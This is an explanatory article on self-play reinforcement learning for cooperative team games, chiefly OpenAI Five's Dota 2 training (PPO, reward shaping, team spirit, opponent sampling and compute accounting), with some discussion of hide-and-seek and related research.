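# Self-play training in cooperative team games: OpenAI Five, hide-and-seek, and what the results cost

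## Self-play, team rewards and how training compute is counted

Self-play is a way of training game-playing software against, and often alongside, current or past copies of itself. It first succeeded in two-player board games such as backgammon and Go. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI got two notable results with teams. On 13 April its system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first AI victory over the world champions of an esport. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that simulated hide-and-seek players learned to build shelters out of boxes and to use ramps to get into them, without being rewarded for touching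 boxes or ramps.

OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents were both trained with an existing, standard learning algorithm run at great scale. OpenAI Five trained on Dota 2 for ten months, and the hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games. This scale raises the question of how much compute the training used. A second question is whether the agents' skill is general, since an agent that has only played copies of itself may have learned only to beat its own habits.

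### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each timestep it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. An episode is one complete play of the game. The policy is the function that maps what the agent has observed to a choice of action. In both OpenAI projects, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for every available action, so the agent can try different actions in the same situation. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the agent earns more reward per episode.

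Reward often comes late. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 timesteps for OpenAI Five, and the winner isn't known until the end. The learner then has to divide credit and blame among all the earlier actions that led to the result. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, uses the standard name for this problem, temporal credit assignment.

The discount factor γ, set slightly below 1, determines how much the agent weighs future rewards. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^k. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a time horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step. With T at 0.133 seconds, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 13 seconds, which is far too short for a plan to take a distant tower. A γ of 0.9993 gives about three minutes. A reward at the horizon still counts for a little over a third of its full value, and rewards beyond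 it count gradually less.

The value function, V, is the network's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from a given situation. It lets the learner judge an action long before the game ends, by comparing successive estimates:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward, s the situation and t the timestep. Suppose winning is worth 1, an attack raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60, and no reward arrives in between. Then δ is about 0.10, and the attack gets credit at once instead of half an hour later. An action's good effects may take several steps to show, so the usual method also adds the later δ's, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step (OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95). The total is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that situation.

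### The PPO update

Given advantages, the basic recipe is to make actions with positive ones more likely and actions with negative ones less likely. Game experience is expensive, though, so it is tempting to take many update steps on the same batch, and then the policy can drift so far from the one that played those games that the data mislead. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which both OpenAI projects used, is a fix for this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, have the learner maximise

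$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

θ stands for the network's parameters now, and θ_old for the parameters that played the games. π(a | s) is the probability that a policy gives to action a in situation s. The ratio ρ therefore starts at 1 and reaches 1.5 when the new policy has become half again as likely to take the action. Â is the advantage, and Ê means the average over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest edge of the band, with ε usually around 0.2, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

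Clipping limits the gain from changing an action's ratio without limiting the penalty. If an action has advantage +1, raising its ratio from 1 to 1.2 increases the objective. Raising it further to 1.5 adds nothing, because min selects the clipped product, which is still 1.2. If the advantage is −1, lowering the ratio increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 0.8. If the ratio has instead risen to 1.5, min selects −1.5 over the clipped −1.2, so the full penalty applies.

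Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task. However, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio, not the ratio itself.

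### Opponents of the right strength, and how they go in circles

An agent that loses or wins every game learns little, since no action stands out as better than another. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) show that under the Elo model used for chess ratings, the win probability against a much weaker opponent flattens out near 1 and the learning signal vanishes. An agent that plays a copy of itself avoids both problems, because its opponent is equally strong and improves as it does. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call the result a natural curriculum, with the right difficulty at every skill level.

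Self-play assumes that a version which beats the previous version also beats all the ones before it. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the current policy always plays rock, an update aimed at beating it leads to paper, the next to scissors and the next back to rock, so nothing has improved even though every version beats its predecessor every time. *NeuPL* (2022) shows the same cycling with neural networks trained on the game. Few games are purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) splits into a part that a single skill rating explains and a part that is all cycles. How well plain self-play works depends on how large the cyclic part is, and for a game like Dota 2 nobody knows that in advance.

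The classical remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version plays the best response to all past play instead of to the latest move. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when ties go to the earlier move: rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The counts of rock, paper and scissors are 1, 3 and 5 after 9 rounds, and 280, 300 and 320 after 900. The shares approach one third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fictitious play converges to such an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

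Only the average converges, though. The newest version keeps changing abruptly. After round 900 its next 61 moves are all rock, and anyone who noticed could beat it every time. This matters for OpenAI Five, which played older versions of itself in a fifth of its training games but, as Berner and colleagues note, used its latest policy rather than an average one. Training against past versions still helps, because it penalises the agent for forgetting how to beat them, but the theorem does not cover this kind of system.

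Bansal and colleagues measured the effect in simulated sumo wrestling. For each of two bodies, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", they trained agents that differed only in how far back in training their opponents came from, then had those agents compete. The figures are average win rates, and draws make up part of the rest.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
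| Newest fifth of past versions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Newest half | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Entire history | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant. The two did best with different amounts of opponent history. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained ant in a small arena is still an obstacle. With so few agents per setting, the middle rows deserve little weight. Bansal and colleagues also found that long training against one line of opponents produced policies that did poorly against agents trained from a different random start. Training a pool of three policies together helped the humanoid noticeably and the ant hardly at all.

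### Where the method came from

Self-play was already an old technique by 2019. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon started from random weights and, after 200,000 games against itself, matched an earlier program trained on expert games. A later version, with some hand-designed inputs added, finished a 40-game session one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie. Tesauro partly credited the dice, which forced variety on games that might otherwise have stayed within a narrow range of play. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures together through contests over a cube, and Baker and colleagues place their hide-and-seek work in that tradition. In 2017 Bansal and colleagues used self-play with PPO to train simulated wrestlers and penalty-takers, which learned to duck and feint without any specific reward for it. Three of those five researchers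 also worked on OpenAI Five, and a fourth worked on hide-and-seek. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) named the process that all these projects exploited. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners generate for one another as they adapt. The paper illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player surrounds territory with black stones and has nothing left to learn after finding the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board. Adding a second player with white stones makes the game rich enough to occupy people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues also note that an autocurriculum can repeat itself forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

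### What a team adds

Credit assignment is harder with teammates because the learner must work out whose action caused the reward as well as which action. In hide-and-seek, every hider gets +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 as soon as a seeker sees any of them. If one hider blocks a doorway while another wanders into the open, both get −1, so the reward counts against blocking the doorway even though it was a good move. The effect of the teammate's wandering averages out only over many games. This is one reason training uses enormous batches of experience, and so presumably accounts for part of its cost. Rewarding each player only for its own results would give a clearer signal but remove any reason to help a teammate.

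Both projects used parameter sharing, in which copies of one network control all the players on a team, each acting on its own inputs. Each player's experience therefore trains the network they all use. The copies can still behave differently because their inputs differ. OpenAI Five's five heroes have nearly identical observations, so the network gets an extra input indicating which hero it is controlling. Sharing seems to be helpful but not necessary. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek agents with separate parameters went through all the same stages of strategy but needed more games.

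It also helps to give the value function more information than the players have. In hide-and-seek, the policy gets only what lies in an agent's field of view, plus some range readings, while the value function gets the full state of the world. If a seeker hidden behind a wall comes round the corner, the value function has already accounted for the likely drop in reward, so training doesn't attribute that drop to the hider's last action. The value function is used only in training, and the policy plays the game without it. In OpenAI Five, by contrast, the policy and value estimates came from one shared network with the same inputs. Berner and colleagues suggest that giving the value function fuller information, as DeepMind's StarCraft II system AlphaStar did, is a promising thing to try in Dota 2.

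None of this restores the guarantee that fictitious play has for two players, because a team of independent learners does not act as one player. Each member's teammates change as they learn, so from its point of view the rules of the game keep changing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) links this problem to difficulty in converging. A team can also settle on a mediocre strategy. Suppose two teammates score 1 if both guard the left gate, 2 if both guard the right and 0 if they split up. Once both have learned to guard the left gate, neither gains by switching alone, so learning may stop there. If the gates were equally good, either choice would work until a new partner arrived who had learned the opposite one. The evidence that self-play works for teams therefore comes from experiments on individual games.

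### Counting the computing

The usual unit for large training runs is the petaflop/s-day, which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* popularised. It equals 10^15 neural-network operations per second sustained for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Like a kilowatt-hour, it measures the total amount of work, regardless of how long the work took. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the time of the match against OG, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. One processor sustaining 10^14 operations per second would need 7,700 days, about 21 years, to do this much work, and a thousand such processors would need a little under eight days.

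The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the work of updating the network. A self-play run also needs machines that run the network forward to choose actions in the training games, and machines with ordinary processors instead of graphics chips that run the game itself. Berner and colleagues estimate that each of these three jobs took about 30% of the money, and that overhead such as coordination and skill ratings took the other 10%. The whole run therefore cost more than three times as much as the counted part, excluding any failed experiments. A faster game simulator can make self-play much cheaper without changing the petaflop/s-day figure.

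## How OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 as a team

In Dota 2, an online game that Valve released in 2013, two teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own spells and abilities. Three paths called lanes run between the bases, with defensive towers along them. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps continually march down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet.

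Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Gold buys items and experience unlocks stronger abilities, so heroes become far more powerful as the game goes on. A team has to decide who collects gold where, and when to stop collecting and gather for a fight or an attack on a tower. It sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings when making these decisions, because the "fog of war" hides the rest. All five heroes see whatever any one of them sees.

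### The size of the problem, and what OpenAI left out

The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game had about 20,000 timesteps. Berner and colleagues put a chess game at about 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. At each timestep, the network controlling a hero received about 16,000 values. Most of them gave the position, health, speed and similar properties of up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings. The values came directly from the game software rather than from the screen, because rendering the images in every training game would have multiplied the computation required.

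Each time it acted, the network picked a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Depending on the action, it also picked a target unit, a position on a 9-by-9 grid, and a delay of up to three frames. These choices allow up to 1,837,080 combinations (30 primary actions × 189 units × 81 positions × 4 delays), but most are impossible or meaningless at any given moment. In the two games against OG, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go.

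OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which abilities to improve, which items to buy, which items to keep ready for use, and where to send the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. So some of the long-range planning came from people, because the items a hero buys strongly affect what it can do half an hour later.

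Berner and colleagues think the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but it became superhuman while still using them. Giving the agent control of a scripted action was also risky, because it sometimes quickly learned never to use the action and so never found the few situations where it would have helped.

### One network, five heroes

Five copies of one network controlled the team. The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a 4,096-unit LSTM (long short-term memory) layer. An LSTM carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each timestep to the next, so it can retain information about things no longer in view. Each copy had its own hidden state. Smaller networks compressed the 16,000 values into a single vector. The LSTM combined this vector with its hidden state, and output layers turned the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

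Rare actions needed their own output layers. In the summer of 2018, the network used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. In August, OpenAI (2018) reported that heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking, presumably because the output had specialised in movement. OpenAI split the output into two copies that could develop separately. It also gave teleporting its own target output for a similar reason.

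The copies also needed the input that indicates which hero each one controls. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) explain why with a game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. Two copies of a network with identical inputs assign the same probabilities to the actions, so the best they can do is choose at random with equal odds. This succeeds half the time, and further training can't improve on it. Patil and colleagues reached a 100% success rate by giving each agent a fresh random number at every step, which ranks the agents and so lets them act differently. A fixed label is a simpler way to tell agents apart. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents share one network, and each has its own identifying number among its inputs so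 that roles can differ. In OpenAI Five, the label was a learned summary of the hero, so it also carried information about what that hero could do.

A few other inputs differed between the copies, mainly the terrain near the hero and the hero's own previous action. A pooling step shared some of this information across the team. For each number in the first quarter of the observation vector, the step took the largest value across the five copies and passed it to all of them. The pooling came before the LSTM, so a copy could receive some information about what its teammates had just seen and done, but not their hidden states.

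### How much of the cooperation came built in

OpenAI Five avoided some of the difficulty of teamwork because every copy of the network received all its teammates' positions, health, items and spell timers at every timestep. If a teammate's mana (the energy that spells use) dropped and one of its spells started recharging, the inputs were enough to work out which spell it had just cast. Human teammates also share a view of the map, but they have to move the camera and click on things to find out what the others are doing.

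Shared parameters also prevented one copy from picking up a new habit while the other four kept the old one. An update that made one copy more inclined to attack in some situation did the same to the rest.

Each copy of the network sampled its own actions, with no central controller assigning tasks. Nothing in the network fixed who should collect gold or lead an attack, so the team had to learn how to divide the work. Buying wards, however, was partly scripted. In human games, the poorest heroes usually buy them. OpenAI Five's network had an extra output that predicted each hero's final rank in wealth within the team, and a script used this prediction to decide who would buy the wards.

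None of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one component) that Berner and colleagues describe removed the shared view, the shared parameters or the pooling, so nobody has measured how much each contributed. The pooling, at least, clearly wasn't essential. OpenAI (2018) wrote that the June version had no explicit communication channel between heroes and was already beating amateur teams, and the network diagram published that month shows no link between the five copies. The professional commentator Blitz, who played against that version, said "it feels like five selfless players". The pooling step appears only in the August diagram (OpenAI, 2018), where it covers 512 of 2,048 values.

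### The reward

Because a win or loss comes so late, OpenAI used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful events along the way. Some went to every hero on the team and some only to the hero responsible. Berner and colleagues list about twenty, including these:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
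| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | That hero |

OpenAI set these numbers at the start of the project, using its staff's knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. A few look odd in isolation, such as the reward of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. It is negative because the killer also gets a lot of gold and experience, so the total reward would otherwise be too high.

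OpenAI made two adjustments to these rewards. The first subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. In self-play the same network controls both sides, so without this step it could learn to avoid fighting and let both teams score well by collecting gold. With the subtraction, if all ten heroes gain 100 gold, each gets a reward of 0. The subtraction also gives teammates a small shared incentive. When an enemy hero dies and gets a reward of −1, the enemy average falls by 0.2, so all five heroes on the other team gain 0.2, even those far away.

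The second adjustment multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes are much stronger late in the game and collect rewards much faster, so without this adjustment training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening. At 30 minutes the factor is 0.216, so a barracks is worth about 1.3, while the win is still worth 5.

One known form of reward shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. OpenAI's rewards resemble it only loosely, and Berner and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't apply. A team member discovered by accident, while debugging, that the agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward. With a certain group of 128 learned parameters set to zero, it won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which is probably why training had never found the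 improvement. Why zero was a good value for those parameters remains unexplained.

### Team spirit

Most of the shaped rewards for fighting and collecting went to individual heroes. To make heroes benefit from each other's success, OpenAI introduced a setting called team spirit, written τ, which runs from 0 to 1. If hero *i* earns ρ_i by its own actions and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero finally receives

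$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ at 0, the first hero keeps the whole reward. With τ at 0.3, it receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is 1 in every case, so team spirit changes only who gets the reward. It doesn't affect rewards that all five heroes receive equally, such as those for towers, so even with τ at 0 the heroes had a common interest in destroying buildings and winning.

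In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) analyse a benefit and a drawback of sharing rewards. In their simplest example, visiting one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for the first visit. If it shares rewards with teammates, the visit may earn a reward immediately because a teammate is collecting at that moment. Agents can learn supporting roles this way. A Dota 2 hero who holds an enemy still while a teammate makes the kill is in a similar position.

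The drawback is that credit assignment gets harder as the team grows, and Radke and colleagues conclude that this can make large teams do worse than small ones. Their agents learn separately and have partly conflicting interests, so the result applies only roughly to OpenAI Five, but OpenAI faced the same trade-off.

OpenAI raised τ during training, from 0.3 to 1.0 in the main run, so that beginners would get clear feedback on their own fighting and skilled players would work for the team. Berner and colleagues tested the early part of this schedule by training agents at several fixed values of τ and measuring their skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, a gap of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate, and the version that beat OG had a rating of 254. Below a rating of about 125, agents trained with τ = 0 improved fastest.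 Those trained at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and agents trained at 0.5 reached 150 and 175 fastest.

The tests stopped there, far below the final agent's level, so it was only a hypothesis that τ = 1 is best late in training. The hypothesis was reasonable, because fully shared rewards come closest to the real aim, which is the team's success. A second, shorter training run, Rerun, gives some reason to doubt that raising τ all the way to 1 matters much. Its τ went no higher than 0.8, yet it eventually beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Rerun differed from the original in many other ways, so this shows only that a very strong team doesn't need fully shared rewards.

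More recently, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of language models with fully shared reward from start to finish. One model plays both a chief executive and up to eight specialists, so, as in OpenAI Five, all members have the same parameters and differ only in their inputs. Every piece of text that any member writes gets the same advantage, based on the team's total reward, regardless of who contributed what. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. These teams began with a model that already had considerable skill, whereas OpenAI Five began with random parameters. The result therefore fits the idea that individual feedback matters most for agents with little skill, though Zarov and colleagues didn't test it.

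### Training on wins alone

Shaped rewards may have taught the heroes to cooperate, as well as what people consider good play. Berner and colleagues trained one small-scale agent whose only reward came from winning or losing. They lengthened its time horizon from three minutes to about an hour so that the result could influence early decisions. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written scripted opponent rated about 100 to 105, which could defeat beginners but not experienced amateurs. It needed much more experience to learn than with shaped rewards.

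This agent played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. That is good evidence that coordinated fighting didn't depend on OpenAI's list of rewards. All five heroes also received the same reward from the first game, so the reward didn't distinguish a hero's contribution from its teammates'. But the agent's rating of 155 was about 100 points below that of the agent that beat OG. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding wins alone could produce teamwork of that standard, or how much training that would take.

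In June 2018, OpenAI reported a similar result from an earlier test in the one-against-one version of the game. An agent rewarded only for winning took about ten times as long to train and reached semi-professional level, well below OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

### Choosing opponents and varying the games

OpenAI Five played older versions of itself in 20% of its training games, but it did not choose among them evenly. Each stored version *i* had a score q_i, and the system selected it with probability p_i proportional to e^{q_i}. Every tenth iteration added the current agent to the store, with a score equal to the highest there. If the stored version won a game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

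$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

N is the number of stored versions and η is 0.01. With 100 versions, one that the system selects 1% of the time loses 0.01 points per defeat, and one that it selects 0.1% of the time loses 0.1 points. Rarely selected versions have fewer chances to lose, so dividing by p_i makes each score fall, on average, in proportion to how often the current agent beats that version, regardless of how often they play. The system gradually stops selecting versions that the agent always beats and keeps selecting those that can still win. Early in training, it quickly stopped selecting older versions. Later it spread its selections over many more of them, a sign that progress had slowed.

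But all these opponents came from the same training run, and human players might do things none of them did. OpenAI had this problem in March 2017, when its first one-against-one agent beat scripted bots but got confused against people. The agent began beating people after OpenAI randomised the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training games. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. This evidence is anecdotal, but it persuaded OpenAI to use the same approach for the team game.

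OpenAI Five's training games varied the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. OpenAI sometimes added items that people usually buy for a given hero, and according to Berner and colleagues, this item selection was the only part of the system that used data from human games. The PPO objective also included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy wouldn't settle on a few actions too early.

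Some of the variation was meant to help the agents learn to kill Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that gives valuable rewards to the team that kills it. Early in training, the agents always lost to Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had thoroughly learned to avoid it. OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that even weak heroes could sometimes kill it.

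At one stage of training, all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came their way. This worked well in the short term but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes, and small changes to the policy didn't get the heroes out of this strategy. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero a random set of lanes at the start of each training game. Until a randomly chosen time, a hero lost 0.15 points for each second it spent outside those lanes, so seven seconds away brought about the same penalty as dying.

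A later ablation found little difference between training with and without lane assignments, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The network and the rest of the training had changed a good deal by then, so the assignments may still have helped when OpenAI introduced them. But the final agent's ability to spread out over the map doesn't seem to have depended on them.

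### How the team played

Skills appeared in a fairly regular order. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, they were collecting gold in the lanes and fighting over the middle one. After several days, they were stealing bonuses from the enemy's side of the map and moving heroes between lanes to outnumber opponents. Later, all five heroes attacked a chain of towers together.

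By June 2018 the team often gave up its own safest lane to take control of the enemy's, which forced the fighting onto ground the opponents found harder to defend. Professional teams had adopted the same tactic only a few years before, and Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. The agents also moved around the map to ambush enemy heroes who had advanced too far.

Berner and colleagues warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously, and their account relies on comments from human players. Early versions of OpenAI Five looked for large group fights instead of building up resources. They either gained a quick advantage and won within 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later versions still relied on group fights but chose them better. They pressed hard when ahead but avoided fights and collected gold when behind.

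The agents also changed how they divided resources. The June version gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually get them last in human games. Later agents concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. This is a division of labour, since the other heroes have to leave gold for them. Rising team spirit would encourage this, because a hero with τ near 1 loses little reward by leaving gold to a teammate who can use it better, but no experiment isolated that effect.

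Some differences from human play remained to the end. People tend to assign heroes to parts of the map and move them only occasionally, while OpenAI Five moved them back and forth much more often. It attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth it. It also readily used items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity.

### Reading plans from the network

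When five heroes converge on a tower, they may be carrying out a plan or just reacting to the same opportunity. To investigate, OpenAI trained small extra networks that took a hero's LSTM output and predicted what would happen to that hero. One set predicted whether the hero would soon help destroy each enemy building. These predictors didn't influence the hero's play, and training them didn't change the main network.

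*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes how a predictor was trained to anticipate events such as attacks. The target value is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each timestep before that. An attack one minute away therefore has a target of about 0.61, and one two minutes away about 0.37. The predictor's output reflects both how likely an event is and how soon it is expected. Training data came in segments of about 34 seconds, too short to include many of the events, so training used the predictor's own estimate at the end of each segment in place of the unknown future.

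In the first game against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team carried it out. The outputs for all five heroes often rose together. In a few cases they stayed low for one or two heroes, and the replay shows those heroes were busy elsewhere during the attack. The outputs also changed with events, rising for two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, as they attacked a tower and falling to zero after enemy heroes chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later without the two heroes.

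Raiman and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. This is striking because training adjusted the LSTM over stretches of only 16 timesteps, or about two seconds. But a successful prediction shows only that the hidden state contains information about the future. A good human spectator can often tell that a tower is about to fall, and the same method also predicted the enemy's attacks, which OpenAI Five did not plan. The differences between heroes are better evidence because their inputs were nearly identical, although each network also received the hero's position and identity. A predictor trained on the raw observations alone would have been a useful comparison, because if it did equally well, the planning interpretation would have little support.

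OpenAI used another of these outputs, the team's probability of winning, to choose heroes. In normal games the teams take turns choosing, but OpenAI Five had trained only with random line-ups. OpenAI calculated the predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 pairings of two teams from the 17 heroes. A search program then chose the hero that gave the team the best predicted chance against the opponent's strongest reply. The estimates reflected how the agents themselves played each hero. Earthshaker's value was low, contrary to the usual human opinion, because the agents had never learned to handle the geometry of one of his spells.

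### The Divine Rapier problem

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 in stages over ten months. Each time OpenAI added heroes, items or inputs, it carried over the trained network with a method it called surgery. Rerun, a later training run, had all of them from the start. One of the items was the Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by any hero, friend or enemy. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their reward and their TrueSkill, a skill rating, went down. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the Rapier, TrueSkill kept rising.

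The original agents had coped with the Rapier. Berner and colleagues suspect that this was because OpenAI added it to the first run in November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1. Rewards swing widely when the weapon changes hands, which may prevent the value function from learning reliable estimates. Unless team spirit is 1 and rewards are fully shared, a hero's reward depends on which teammate earns the gold and kills that the weapon brings. That would explain the swings when a teammate picks up the Rapier, but not when an enemy does.

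OpenAI didn't test this explanation, for instance by giving Rerun the Rapier only after raising its team spirit. Still, the failure shows that the final rules and a working algorithm were not enough to reproduce everything the first run had learned. Earlier learning had also limited what the team could learn about Roshan, because agents that met him too early learned to avoid him for good.

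## What OpenAI Five cost to train, and the cheaper second run

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch on its finished version of Dota 2, using about a fifth of the compute it had used for OpenAI Five. Both runs used Rapid, a system OpenAI built to run PPO on thousands of machines in Google's cloud. In April 2019, OpenAI wrote that most of the research effort had gone into reaching this scale and making use of it.

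### How the machines shared the work

Ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the Dota 2 games, and a pool of graphics chips (GPUs) ran the neural network. At each timestep, a game sent its observations to the GPUs, which processed observations in batches of about 60 and sent back actions. The game continued in the meantime, so each action was a response to the observation one timestep earlier. This slowed the heroes' reactions slightly but kept both groups of machines busy. The games ran at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many, which produced slightly more gameplay in total.

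Every 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of game time, each game sent its record to a second pool of GPUs, called optimizers. Each optimizer stored recent experience in a buffer, drew 120 random samples of 16 timesteps from it, and calculated how the network's parameters should change. The optimizers then averaged their results and all applied the same update. With 1,536 optimizers at the peak, one update used 120 × 16 × 1,536 = 2,949,120 timesteps. Every 32 updates, the optimizers published a new version of the network, and the GPUs that chose actions switched to it mid-game.

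Berner and colleagues give these figures for the two runs:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| CPUs running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Timesteps per update | 0.98 to 3.1 million | 0.98 million |
| Compute for updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |

Rerun used 100 CPUs for every optimizer GPU because Dota 2 takes a lot of computation to run. It is a commercial game with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and it was not designed for fast simulation. The ratio of CPUs to GPUs was even higher at the start of the project. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* reported 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs in June 2018.

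### What the compute figure covers

By its match against OG, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, by OpenAI's count. It trained for 180 days, playing about 250 years of the game per day. The training was spread over ten months because OpenAI sometimes had to restart it or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI Five had used 820 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time OpenAI switched it off on 22 April 2019. OpenAI's figures for earlier agents were far lower, at 8 petaflop/s-days for the one-against-one agent, 11 for the team version of June 2018 and 35 for that of early August.

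To get the figure of 770, Berner and colleagues split the run into stretches with a constant setup. For each stretch, they multiplied the number of updates by the number of optimizer GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update. The result therefore covers only the updates, which accounted for about 30% of the cost in dollars.

It also leaves out small studies, false starts and idle machines, as compute figures for AI systems usually do. Surgery makes it harder to decide what to count. Suppose a team trains for five months and then changes the game. The usual count includes those months if the team keeps the old network, but not if it starts again from random parameters, even though it used the same amount of compute on them either way. Berner and colleagues advise taking OpenAI Five's figure "with a large grain of salt" for this reason, but consider Rerun's figure free of the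 problem.

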